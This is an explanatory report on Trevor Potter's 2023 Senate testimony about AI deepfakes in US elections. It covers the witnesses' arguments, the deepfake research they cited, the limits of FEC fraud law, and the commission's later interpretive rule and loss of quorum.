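# Trevor Potter's Testimony on AI and Elections to the Senate Rules Committee, September 2023

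## What was the hearing, and who was Trevor Potter?

On 27 September 2023, the US Senate Committee on Rules and Administration held a hearing on how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect American elections. Five witnesses testified under oath, including Trevor Potter, a Washington lawyer and former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law in civil cases. Potter told the senators that AI could leave voters unable to judge who was really speaking in a political message, or whether an event it depicted had happened. He asked Congress to change the law in three ways.

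Committee rules generally limit each witness to five minutes and call for a written statement at least three business days in advance, so Potter gave a short speech and filed a much longer paper, *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023), which fills nine pages of the printed record. Both versions make the same argument, but the wording of the proposals differs in places, and the written version has most of the examples and legal detail.

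### The committee and the calendar

Senate Rule XXV gives the Rules Committee jurisdiction over "corrupt practices" and "federal elections generally", according to the committee's *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025). Senate bills on election law and campaign finance therefore go to this committee, and both of the AI bills that senators discussed that afternoon were already before it.

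Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska was the ranking member, the committee's senior Republican. Eleven of the committee's seventeen members attended, according to the official record, the Senate Rules Committee's *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023). The other Democrats were Chuck Schumer (then majority leader), Mark Warner, Jeff Merkley, Alex Padilla, Jon Ossoff, Michael Bennet and Peter Welch. The other Republicans were Bill Hagerty and Katie Britt, though Britt left without asking a question.

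The next presidential election was just over thirteen months away, and Klobuchar wanted legislation in time for it. She hoped to move some of the bills by the end of the year, and she kept the hearing record open for only a week because, she said, "we are trying to be speedy". Two weeks before the hearing, Schumer and three Senate colleagues had convened the first of a series of forums on AI, with experts from industry, unions and nonprofits.

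### Deepfakes, disclaimers and the FEC

Much of the discussion was about deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated or altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Potter used the word in much this sense in his written statement. He added that automation itself was not the problem and that some uses of AI in campaigns were fairly harmless.

In American election law, a disclaimer is a statement in an ad that usually tells the audience who paid for it. The FEC's guidance for campaigns, *Advertising and disclaimers*, gives the example "Paid for by the Sam Jones for Congress Committee." For television and radio ads, the "stand by your ad" provision also requires a candidate who authorizes an ad to say in it, in his or her own voice, that he or she approved it. On television, the written notice must stay on screen for at least four seconds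 and take up at least four percent of the picture's height. An AI disclaimer would be a new kind of notice because it would tell viewers how the ad was made, not only who paid for it.

Congress set up the FEC in 1975 to administer the Federal Election Campaign Act. The agency oversees the money in campaigns for the House, Senate, presidency and vice presidency, and anyone may file a complaint with it. Despite its name, it has no authority over voting, voter fraud, voter intimidation or election results, according to its *Introduction to campaign finance and elections*. State election offices and the Justice Department handle those.

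Its design also makes it slow to act. The FEC explains in *Leadership and structure* that it has six seats, that no party may hold more than three of them, and that any official action needs four votes. A full commission that splits on party lines can do nothing. The commissioners had deadlocked in the summer of 2023 over whether to take up deceptive AI ads at all, and by the time of the hearing they were collecting public comments on whether they had the power to regulate them. (In 2026 four of the six seats stood vacant, which left too few commissioners to act on anything.)

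### The two bills

Klobuchar was a lead sponsor of both 2023 bills. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 2770) would have prohibited distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media about candidates for federal office. "Materially deceptive" means false in a way that would change how a reasonable viewer understands what a person said or did. The REAL Political Advertisements Act (S. 1596) would have required a disclosure in any political ad containing images or video made with generative AI.

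The two bills had very different prospects. Klobuchar had introduced S. 2770 only fifteen days before the hearing, with Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and Democrat Chris Coons. By the hearing, Bennet and a third Republican, Pete Ricketts, had joined them. S. 1596 dated from May, and its sponsors were all Democrats. It still had no Republican support the following year, when Madison Alder reported on it for the news site FedScoop.

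Hawley, Collins and Ricketts, the Republicans who backed Klobuchar's S. 2770, did not sit on the Rules Committee, so she had no partners on the bill among the eight Republicans on her own committee.

### Potter's career

Potter had spent most of his career in Republican politics and campaign finance law, often in both at once. He was deputy general counsel to George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign, according to *Trevor Potter*, a profile by the business research group The Conference Board. Bush later appointed him to the FEC, where he served from 1991 to 1995 and was chairman in 1994, according to a profile by the debate organization Open to Debate, also titled *Trevor Potter*.

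He then served as general counsel to John McCain's presidential campaigns of 2000 and 2008. Between those campaigns, he advised the drafters of the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, better known as McCain-Feingold after McCain and the Democratic senator Russ Feingold. He founded the Campaign Legal Center the same year, a nonpartisan nonprofit that works for stronger campaign finance rules and their consistent enforcement. He has also taught campaign finance at the University of Virginia and at Oxford.

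The public knew Potter best as the lawyer for Stephen Colbert's super PAC on *The Colbert Report*, where he explained to viewers what the law allowed. The comedian set up the PAC, Americans for a Better Tomorrow, Tomorrow, during the 2012 election. It was a real super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to *Trevor Potter bio*, his biography for the Senate committee, the program won a Peabody Award for its reporting on money in politics.

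Potter's Republican background was useful to Klobuchar, the chairwoman, who was seeking Republican votes. She introduced him as a former Republican chairman of the FEC and mentioned his work for McCain, whom she called a friend. Later, when she wanted someone to explain why a ban on deceptive AI content would be constitutional, she turned to Potter and began by saying, "You were a Republican appointee". His FEC experience also helped with questions about existing law. Merkley used most of his five minutes to ask Potter which kinds of false or distorted campaign ads were already illegal, and the Minnesota secretary of state also deferred to Potter on that question.

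Potter came to argue for tighter rules, which his organization campaigns for, so he was not a neutral expert. The transcript shows no sign that his party history swayed the Republicans at the hearing. Fischer and Hagerty, the only Republicans who asked questions, directed all of them to the two witnesses who doubted the need for new law.

### What Klobuchar and Fischer wanted

Klobuchar opened with a few recent fakes of politicians. She wanted Congress to ban the most egregious deceptions, within constitutional limits, require disclaimers on other ads that use AI, and give the FEC the power it needed. She did not try to settle whether the agency already had that power, but said that if doubt about it was holding the commissioners back, "there is nothing wrong with spelling it out". She also counted on the states, several of which were passing their own laws.

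Potter's remedies matched this plan closely. In his spoken testimony he called them "three paths flagged by the Chair in her opening remarks", although he discussed them in a different order, starting with the FEC. The match was probably not a coincidence, since the same three proposals are in his written statement, which under the committee's rules he should have filed days before Klobuchar spoke.

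Fischer set conditions for legislation but did not reject it. She acknowledged that people could use AI to make deceptive or fraudulent ads, but said campaigns could also use it to reach voters more cheaply, and others could use it to check whether a recording was authentic. She said Congress should first examine how existing laws applied, then scrutinize any proposal that restricted speech, because the First Amendment bars the government from policing protected speech. She asked for "a careful balance between protecting the public, protecting innovation, and protecting speech", and warned that well-meant rules rushed into law could do damage.

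### The other four witnesses

Steve Simon had been Minnesota's secretary of state, and its chief election administrator, since 2015. In his written *Testimony of The Honorable Steve Simon, Minnesota Secretary of State* (2023), he called AI "an emerging and powerful amplifier of existing threats" rather than a threat to democracy in itself. He recalled a paper leaflet, from at least twenty years earlier, that told people in one neighborhood to vote on different days according to their surnames, and he asked the senators to imagine the same lie in a convincing email or deepfake. Simon also raised the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest person gains when real recordings can be dismissed as fakes. He favored a federal law and thought courts could apply a test of material deception. In his spoken testimony he praised S. 2770 and the REAL Political Ads Act, but his written testimony pairs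 S. 2770 with the Honest Ads Act, a separate bill.

Maya Wiley led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, and had earlier been counsel to the mayor of New York City. She mainly argued that election disinformation harms communities of color most. In her *Statement of Maya Wiley* (2023), she cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives in 2016 had targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. She argued that AI would make such campaigns faster and larger while social media companies were cutting the staff who policed their platforms. She therefore wanted oversight of those companies as well as rules for AI, proposals that went well beyond the advertising law Potter was discussing.

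The other two witnesses, whom Fischer introduced, were the skeptics. Neil Chilson, a senior research fellow at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, had been acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. He described how an ordinary political ad is made and said AI was involved in nearly every step, from the camera's focus to the final edit. A rule requiring disclosure of AI content could therefore cover every campaign ad without informing voters. He argued that if the concern is deception, Congress should regulate the deceptive result rather than the tool. He also doubted that AI mattered much to misinformation campaigns, because he thought the hard part was spreading the material, not making it.

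Ari Cohn was free speech counsel at TechFreedom, a technology policy nonprofit, and had been a First Amendment lawyer for more than a decade. He told the senators that the Constitution protects even false political speech, and that a law restricting such speech must pass the most rigorous test courts apply. He saw no evidence that AI posed a unique threat to political debate, and thought the usual remedy of answering false statements with true ones would still work. He made one large exception for lies about where, when or how to vote, which he said were especially damaging and where the government's interest was "at its most compelling".

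### The nods

After the five opening statements, Klobuchar asked the whole panel whether they agreed that the use of AI to deceive voters and undermine elections posed at least a risk. The transcript has only "[Nods in the affirmative.]" She then asked whether Congress should work to put guardrails in place to protect voters, and got the same response.

Klobuchar emphasized this in closing, saying that every witness had acknowledged both the danger to democracy and the need for guardrails. It was a real concession from Chilson and Cohn, who had warned against hasty legislation minutes before, and it meant that nobody on the panel was arguing for doing nothing. But agreeing that there was "at least a risk" committed them to little, and "guardrails" could mean anything from Cohn's preferred media literacy programs to a criminal statute. Klobuchar had acknowledged these differences when she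 asked the question, saying "I know we vary on how to do this".

In his spoken testimony, Potter asked Congress to extend the FEC's fraud rule to anyone who falsely claims to speak for a candidate, to ban the use of AI for electoral fraud or manipulation, and to require disclosure when AI has materially altered or falsified electoral content.

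## What dangers did Potter describe, and how strong was the evidence?

Potter began his argument in his written statement with the amount of money spent on elections. He cited estimates from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political spending, that the 2020 federal elections cost more than $14.4 billion and the 2022 midterms about $8.9 billion, each a record for its kind. Candidates, parties and outside groups spend much of this money on ads and other messages, and voters have to decide which to believe. Campaign law helps voters by requiring many ads to show who paid for them.

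Potter thought that help would no longer be enough with AI. A voter may know who paid for an ad but not whether the candidate really said the words in it or the event it shows really happened. He conceded that Photoshop, voice actors and impersonators could already deceive people, but said AI made the deception easy, cheap and realistic. Voters could then misjudge candidates, and candidates would struggle to get their real message across. If people could no longer trust what they saw, more of them might give up on politics.

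Potter had little evidence that deepfakes further reduce trust in elections or that distrust keeps people from voting. He cited a Brookings Institution poll in which only 20 percent of Americans felt "very confident" in the integrity of the election system, but this shows only that trust was already low. He acknowledged that nobody could say for certain how deepfake ads might affect a particular election.

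### Three recent fakes

Potter gave no examples in his opening remarks. In his written statement he described three, without naming the politicians or groups involved.

In Potter's first example, a super PAC that opposed Donald Trump used AI to imitate his voice in an ad that ran in Iowa in the summer of 2023. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley Before the U.S. Senate* (2023), the online version of her written statement, Wiley identified the group as Never Back Down, which supported Florida governor Ron DeSantis for president. This was Potter's mildest example, because Trump had posted the words on social media, though he had never spoken them, and only the voice was fake. Potter argued that if the super PAC had not publicly acknowledged using AI, any listener could reasonably have believed that Trump was speaking.

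The second example went further. DeSantis's presidential campaign released an ad with AI images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became a public face of the COVID-19 response. The scene never took place. Potter did not say whether the campaign had labeled the images, but he thought a reasonable person could easily have believed them.

Potter's third example came from Chicago's 2023 mayoral race. An account on X (formerly Twitter) called "Chicago Lakefront News" posted a video in which the candidate Paul Vallas appeared to say that in his day a police officer could kill 17 or 18 people and "no one would bat an eye". The account gave no sign that the video was fake, and nobody knew who had paid for it. Thousands of people reportedly watched it before it came down.

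Existing law applied differently to these three makers (a super PAC, a campaign and an anonymous account). Wiley added an example of how easily a disclosure can be lost. The makers of a video of President Biden announcing a military draft for Ukraine had acknowledged that it was a deepfake, but other people shared it without that context, and one misleading tweet drew more than 8 million views.

### Voting instructions, foreign operations and targeting

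Potter also worried that deepfakes could tell people the wrong place or date to vote, or tell eligible voters that they were not eligible. Klobuchar described an accidental example of such misinformation. She had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an address that does not exist there.

Potter was also concerned about foreign governments. In his written statement, he cited reports that suspected Chinese operatives had already used AI images to inflame American political divisions. In his spoken testimony, he said that foreign adversaries might not favor any candidate and might simply want "to create chaos and sow distrust".

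Only the written version discusses microtargeting, which means showing different messages to small groups of voters based on data about them. Potter imagined an AI system that would collect data on people's tastes and habits, sort people by the ideas they were likely to accept, and show each group a suitable ad. In theory, every person could see a slightly different version, which the system would keep adjusting as people reacted. Voters would not know what a campaign was telling their neighbors, so it could make conflicting promises without anyone noticing. Potter offered no example of AI being used this way. At the hearing, Schumer said that chatbots could already target millions of individual voters for political persuasion.

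### Why Chilson and Cohn doubted the threat

Chilson argued that cheaper fakes would not greatly increase successful deception. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration* (2023), he reasoned that people who want to manipulate an election have limited time and money and look for the cheapest method that works. Deceptive text messages and emails don't require AI, and he thought generative AI did little to lower the cost of distributing them. Honest campaigns and fact-checkers would have the same tools, so he expected more political speech of every kind but no change in the ratio of truth to lies.

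*Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), a RAND commentary published a few months later, made a similar case. It argued that conventional media were often the easier choice, since a popular deepfake of Tom Cruise had taken months of training, expensive graphics processors and a skilled actor. Unlike Chilson's argument, this one depended on how expensive the technology was at the time. Distribution could remain the main obstacle even if fakes were free to make.

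But Chilson's own account of digital advertising partly supports Potter. He described algorithms that deliver an ad to a chosen audience, then adjust its delivery and content to get the most email sign-ups. If AI improves targeting as well as production, it also affects the stage that Chilson considered decisive.

Cohn wrote in *Testimony of Ari Cohn* (2023) that deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election despite many warnings. He also doubted that they changed votes, because polarized voters tend to distrust material that makes their own candidate look bad. At the hearing he added that people had promptly identified, and often ridiculed, the few AI fakes in the campaign then under way.

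Potter's account of 2020 was well supported. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, also concluded that deepfakes had not played the part some people feared, since there were easier ways to lie. But the 2020 election was weak evidence about 2024, because the tools had since become much more widely available.

### The replies

Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he completely disagreed with members of the panel on a number of topics and wished they could see the classified briefings he received. He called Russia's 2016 interference "child's play" compared with what the new tools could do. Nobody outside those briefings could check that claim. His public example was a fake depiction of the Pentagon burning, which had briefly disrupted the stock market. It showed that a fake could affect behavior before anyone corrected it, but the people affected were traders, not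 voters.

Wiley came closest to answering Chilson's point about distribution. She said chatbots and text messages could greatly extend the reach of disinformation, particularly to communities that are easier to frighten or mislead about voting.

Michael Bennet listed cases in which disinformation had already done serious harm. False stories on WhatsApp about child abductors in India in 2018 had led to the killing of at least two dozen innocent people, and the United Nations had found that Facebook played a "determining role" in the genocide in Myanmar. These cases mostly involved ordinary posts spread by large platforms, which is closer to Chilson's view of the problem than to Potter's. In Bennet's one AI example, Chinese operatives claimed that a secret American weather weapon had caused the Maui wildfires of August 2023, and illustrated the claim with what appeared to be AI-generated photographs.

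Alex Padilla thought AI could also help fight disinformation, for example by finding the "super spreaders" responsible for much of it. He warned that a legal campaign by the far right was discouraging disinformation research, citing the Election Integrity Partnership, a project led by Stanford and the University of Washington that tracked false claims about elections.

### The studies cited at the hearing

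Merkley and Cohn disagreed most sharply over the evidence. Merkley said that 85 percent of people who saw deepfakes in a 2020 study found them credible. He did not name the study, and the figure does not match the main results of two well-known experiments from that year.

*Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes?* (Dobber et al., 2020) tested 278 people in the Netherlands. About half watched a deepfake of a Christian Democratic politician joking about the crucifixion, and the rest watched the original video. The University of Amsterdam (2020) announced that most participants had accepted the fake as genuine, but on a seven-point credibility scale the deepfake averaged 3.70 and the real video 4.18. Eighty-four people gave the fake a low mark, but only twelve of them said that someone had probably manipulated it. Many of the others were expressing distrust of politicians.

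For *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three cuts of a fake Barack Obama video. One cut revealed that the video was fake. The other two fooled no more people than it did, but they left more people unsure whether the video was real.

Cohn answered Merkley by citing a 2021 study of a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The study was an early version of Barari, Lucas and Munger's *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025). In the fall of 2020, the researchers showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video and the text each deceived 42 percent of the people shown them, and the audio deceived 44 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos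 no more deceptive than other fake news*. The video did not lower opinions of Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack ad did.

Cohn reported the main finding correctly. Merkley accused Cohn of saying that deepfakes were not credible, but Cohn had said only that they were not *uniquely* credible. Merkley still had a point, because a fake that deceives four viewers in ten is a problem even if a false headline deceives just as many. But the finding weakens Potter's claim that seeing something with one's own eyes is especially persuasive. Potter mentioned research supporting that claim but did not name any.

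Cohn was less accurate about the remedy when he told the senators that digital literacy and political knowledge "uniformly" helped people recognize deepfakes. In the Warren experiment, people who knew more about politics did no better than anyone else. In a second test, the researchers asked participants to pick out the fakes, a warning that voters scrolling through a feed rarely get. People who knew more about politics did better in that test, but even they judged only about five of eight videos correctly.

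Wiley said that in a RAND study, about 30 to 50 percent of more than 2,500 people took a deepfake to be accurate. Her numbers resemble those in an August 2022 summary by the Challenger Center (2022), an education nonprofit that took part in the research. Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) published the full results in *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination* a month before the hearing. They showed 3,035 adults, teachers, school principals and students four short clips of people talking about climate change, some real and some fake.

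Depending on the group, 27 to 50 percent of answers did not correctly identify whether a clip was real. These figures include answers from people who mistook real clips for fakes or could not tell, so they don't measure the share who believed a deepfake. Wiley also said that seeing a fake repeatedly, from different sources, strengthened belief in it. The researchers had tested exposure to a series of clips, each with a different speaker, rather than repeated exposure to the same fake. Teachers, principals and students became worse at spotting fakes as they watched more clips, but the general adult sample showed no such effect.

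### Does being fooled change a vote?

Later experiments support Potter's claim that people have trouble recognizing fakes. *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports a large experiment in which people struggled to identify AI-generated images, audio and video from publicly available tools. Obvious flaws still help viewers, and *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes unnatural movements, extra limbs and inconsistent lighting as the main signs of an AI video. Viewers can rely on these signs only while the tools keep making such mistakes.

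Plausible lies may be harder to catch than sensational ones. In the second test by Barari and colleagues, 89 percent of viewers recognized a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21 percent recognized one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about taxes.

The evidence about voting is much weaker. In the Dutch experiment, the deepfake lowered the politician's average rating from 4.62 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale, but had no significant effect on opinions of the party. People who had previously voted for the party barely changed their view of the politician, as Cohn would have predicted.

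The same experiment was a small test of Potter's fears about microtargeting. Dobber and colleagues expected the crucifixion joke to hurt the politician more among Christians, whom a campaign could target, but Christians in general did not react more strongly than nonreligious viewers. Very religious people who had voted for the party rated the politician lower after the fake, at 4.72 against 5.43 in the comparison group. However, that comparison involved only 24 people. The researchers also chose the message themselves, so the experiment did not test an AI system that could write a different message for each voter and learn from the response.

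Fakes can also affect memory. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6 percent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 percent for audio or video deepfakes and 25 percent for better ones made with a paid service. This is some evidence for Potter's view that realistic fakes are especially powerful, but the effect on political attitudes was modest for one of the two stories and absent for the other.

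A 2026 experiment at Utah Valley University came closer to measuring votes. According to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, the researchers asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, then showed each person a real or deepfake video arguing for or against it. The deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as the real videos. In a 2024 study, the university had found that most participants could not reliably tell real videos from fake ones (Utah Valley University, 2026).

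This is a striking result about persuasion, but it offers limited evidence about fraud. The initiative was invented, so participants had no existing loyalties on it, and the video's argument may have persuaded them regardless of who seemed to be making it. They also stated an intention in a survey rather than voting.

### Distrust and the liar's dividend

Potter's prediction about distrust has better support than his critics acknowledged. In the British experiment, people left uncertain by the fake Obama video also reported less trust in news on social media, even after Chadwick and Vaccari accounted for their earlier level of trust.

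Such doubt creates the liar's dividend, which Simon had raised at the hearing. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found across several studies that politicians could gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. The tactic worked for politicians across the political spectrum, but calling a real video a deepfake was less convincing than denying a written report.

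Party loyalty makes the problem worse. In the Warren researchers' second test, 50 percent of Republicans believed a genuine recording of Obama suggesting a post-election deal with the Russian president, but only 20 percent of Democrats did. Knowing that deepfakes exist gives people a reason to reject real evidence they dislike, so a deepfake can do this damage without convincing anyone.

### The 2024 and 2026 elections

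One of Potter's warnings came true within four months. In January 2024, about 20,000 New Hampshire residents received a robocall that imitated Biden's voice and urged them to skip the state's primary. The number of calls does not measure how many people stayed home because of them. Later that year, Elon Musk shared an ad that used a clone of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice.

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and concluded that people had exaggerated the threat. A reader commenting on their essay summarized their argument that cheap fakes, which need no AI, were far more common and just as effective. That fits what Chilson told the Senate. But a collection of known deepfakes provides little evidence about undetected ones, and it cannot show how any of them affected votes.

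By the 2026 midterm campaign, deepfakes had also become a recognizable style of political advertising. KSL described such ads that June as "generally off-putting and creatively lacking". They may still do harm when they are unconvincing. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reported on an experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the footage was false, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

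## What did existing election law miss, and how would Potter have changed it?

Federal law already banned fraudulent misrepresentation, which is falsely claiming to speak or raise money for a candidate or party. Potter wanted the FEC to confirm that this ban covered AI and Congress to widen it. How much either step would achieve depends on the wording of the ban in the Federal Election Campaign Act, 52 U.S.C. § 30124.

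### What the statute covers

Part (a) of the section applies only to candidates for federal office and their employees and agents. It bars them from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves, or an organization they control, as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" another candidate or party (quoted in Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues, *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. 30124*, 2024). The misrepresentation must also concern a matter "damaging" to that candidate or party. According to the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), this means that the impersonator intended to suppress votes for the candidate or party.

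Part (b) bars anyone from falsely claiming to represent a federal candidate or party, but only when they do so to solicit contributions. In 2010, a federal court ruled against the founder of the "Republican Victory Committee", who had raised nearly $50,000 by falsely presenting the group as an official arm of the Republican Party. The rule would cover a super PAC that cloned a candidate's voice to ask for donations, but not one that did so to win votes.

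### Where Potter drew the line

Merkley, the Oregon Democrat, described a series of increasingly dishonest ads and asked Potter which were illegal. According to the Senate Rules Committee's transcript, Potter said a candidate could legally warp or blur an opponent's picture. He thought a candidate could probably also misdescribe an opponent's position, because that was only a mischaracterization.

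Potter first said false quotations were legal, then reconsidered ("well, wait a minute"). He said that if a candidate deliberately made up a quotation and attributed it to an opponent, the FEC would consider whether that misrepresented the opponent. Finally, Merkley asked about a completely falsified digital image of an opponent saying something he or she had never said. Potter thought this already broke the law if a candidate made it, and he wanted the FEC to make that clear.

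Potter distinguished between characterizing an opponent and fabricating what the opponent said or did. Later in the hearing, he treated misleadingly trimmed clips of real speeches as legal because the politicians had actually said the words.

The statute itself forbids candidates to misrepresent *themselves* as speaking for someone else. A candidate who releases a fake video of an opponent misrepresents the opponent, but does not necessarily claim to speak on the opponent's behalf. Potter's organization, Campaign Legal Center, paraphrased the rule in a way that clearly covers deepfakes. Its comment to the FEC with Protect Democracy, three weeks after the hearing, said that a candidate "cannot fraudulently misrepresent that another candidate is speaking" in order to damage that candidate (Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, 2023).

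### Is depicting an opponent the same as speaking for one?

Sean Cooksey, the Republican who chaired the FEC in 2024, concluded that a deepfake of an opponent was more like defamation, which is a matter for state courts. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, he relied on the commission's past cases, which depended on whether an ad hid its source. In 2000 a Republican House campaign in California mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The only sign of the real sender was a disclaimer in very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe that the campaign had broken the law. But in 1993 the FEC had found no violation in a "satirical" mailer that falsely attributed statements to a candidate, because a disclaimer identified the real sender.

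Some of the record supports Potter. In 2002, the FEC illustrated a violation of the rule with a candidate who distributes damaging letters and fraudulently attributes them to an opponent. An unsigned fake recording does much the same. Allen Dickerson, another Republican commissioner, also read the statute broadly at a meeting in August 2023. According to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate ‘deepfake’ political ads moves forward* (2023), he said that posting a doctored document or airbrushing a photograph, "if intended to deceive, would already violate our statute".

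Potter's answer to Merkley was therefore defensible, but he was more confident than the FEC's past decisions justified. Under those decisions, a campaign is probably safe if it puts its name on a deepfake and at greater risk if it disguises the source.

### Potter's amendment

In his spoken testimony, Potter asked Congress to extend part (a) from candidates to "any person". His written statement also proposed dropping the requirement that the matter be damaging. Neither idea was new. Potter noted that the FEC had asked Congress to expand the law every year since 2004. The agency wanted it to cover anyone who claimed to act for a candidate or for a political committee, real or fictitious. Dickerson said at a 2023 meeting that he fully supported asking for wider jurisdiction.

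The amendment would have closed a large loophole, because super PACs and other outside groups pay for much of the advertising in federal elections. But it left the words "for or on behalf of" in place, so it would not have settled whether depicting an opponent counts as speaking for that opponent. The effect is clearest in four cases, the first three from Potter's written statement.

| Fake | Current law | With Potter's amendment |
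|---|---|---|
| A super PAC's clone of Trump's voice | Not covered | Probably covered, unless naming the super PAC in the ad is enough |
| The DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Fauci | Disputed | Still disputed |
| The Chicago video of Paul Vallas | Not covered | Not covered |
| An anonymous message giving the wrong voting date | Not covered | Not covered, unless it claims to come from a candidate or party |

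Current law covers only candidates and their agents, which includes the DeSantis campaign but not the super PAC. But the Republican National Committee argued to the FEC that the law prohibits only impersonation, and that the campaign had never claimed to act for Trump. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) describes this argument and the opposing one from Public Citizen, the consumer group that had asked the FEC for a rule on deepfakes.

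The statute covers only federal candidates and Vallas was running for mayor, so Potter's amendment would not have applied to the Chicago video. Potter used the video to show what was at stake but did not mention this limit.

A fake that gives a false voting date can fall outside the amendment because its anonymous creator may have no connection to a campaign, the voice may be an election official's, and the lie need not hurt any particular candidate. Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy gave the similar example of a fake election administrator telling voters that any past criminal conviction disqualified them for life. When Merkley asked about a fake Barack Obama telling people to vote on Wednesday, Simon thought it was arguably illegal, though perhaps not under election law. Cohn wrote that existing laws against deceiving people about voting procedures already appeared to cover AI.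 Potter wanted a separate ban partly because he knew the amendment would not cover fakes like these.

### The FEC's decision

Potter's other request, a rule confirming that AI was covered, did not require Congress to act. Public Citizen had petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for one in May 2023. On 22 June, the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines over whether even to invite public comment (Gersony, 2023, *FEC says it doesn't have authority to regulate AI content*). Public Citizen's president, Robert Weissman, called the result "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency", the news site Common Dreams reported.

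Public Citizen filed again in July, and in August the commission voted unanimously to take comments. The proposed rule would have applied only to candidates and their agents, and would have exempted ads that clearly disclosed that the content was AI-generated and did not show real events. The group warned that the rule would be no "panacea" because the statute was narrow.

The FEC received more than 2,000 comments. On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, it decided not to write a new regulation and instead adopted a short interpretive rule. The rule confirmed that the statute was "technology neutral" and that AI was one of many ways to break it. The vote was 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, a notice from the AAPC, the trade association for political consultants.

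The commissioners had different reasons. Cooksey mainly objected that the FEC lacked authority over deceptive AI. He cited Klobuchar's two bills as evidence, arguing that Congress would not still be debating whether to grant that power if the agency already had it. He also thought that the FEC lacked technical expertise, that campaigns had made little use of AI so far, and that a ban would probably violate the First Amendment. He told Axios (2024) that the agency should wait for direction from Congress.

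Trey Trainor, another Republican, agreed that the FEC lacked authority but did not want Congress to grant it. He asked in *Artificial intelligence is free speech, let's treat it that way* (Washington Examiner, 2024) how much AI in an ad would be too much, and doubted that the FEC could answer such questions.

Two Democrats, Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, worked with Trainor and Dickerson on the interpretive rule. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* (2024), Lindenbaum and Broussard called the rule "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would do more. Ellen Weintraub, the third Democrat, was less satisfied. She accepted that the statute was limited, but thought the FEC could have issued a rule before the election if it had moved faster. A rule could have explained how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation, whether a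 disclaimer made a difference and whether a deepfake had to be deliberately deceptive.

The interpretive rule resolved none of these important questions. A campaign lawyer could not tell from it whether the Fauci images were legal. It gave Potter the confirmation he had asked for in September 2023, but not the binding rule. It does not bind the commission or the public, and it creates no rights or duties (FEC, 2024).

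### An agency without a quorum

Since 1 May 2025, the FEC has lacked the four members it needs to act, according to its court notice (2026). Without a quorum, it cannot issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, as the Congressional Research Service explains, although the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. The commission therefore could not adopt an AI rule or penalize anyone for a deepfake during the 2026 midterm campaign.

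President Trump announced two nominees in February 2026. In April Broussard, by then the chair, urged the administration and the Senate to act on them. "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four," she wrote in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026). The nominees were still unconfirmed at the midterms. The Senate was expected to vote on them, along with more than 100 other nominees, on the evening of 7 December, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

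Confirming the nominees, Stow and Woodson, would give the FEC just enough members to act again. They would join Broussard and Lindenbaum, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Any one of the four members could then block a rule or an enforcement case.

### Disclaimers for AI

Potter's third proposal was a disclaimer telling voters that an ad used AI, which the existing "Paid for by" notice does not do.

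Potter would have banned the worst fakes and required disclaimers for other material uses of AI. In his written statement, he offered two versions of the disclaimer. A basic one would say only that the ad used AI, while a detailed one might also explain how the sponsor had used AI and what it depicted, altered or imitated. Candidates already have to "stand by" their ads, and he wanted sponsors to stand by their use of AI in the same way.

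Potter based his constitutional argument on *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let corporations and unions spend freely on elections but upheld disclosure rules. Justice Anthony Kennedy had written that voters need to know who is speaking to weigh the message. Potter told Klobuchar that voters had an even more urgent need to know when the apparent speaker was fake.

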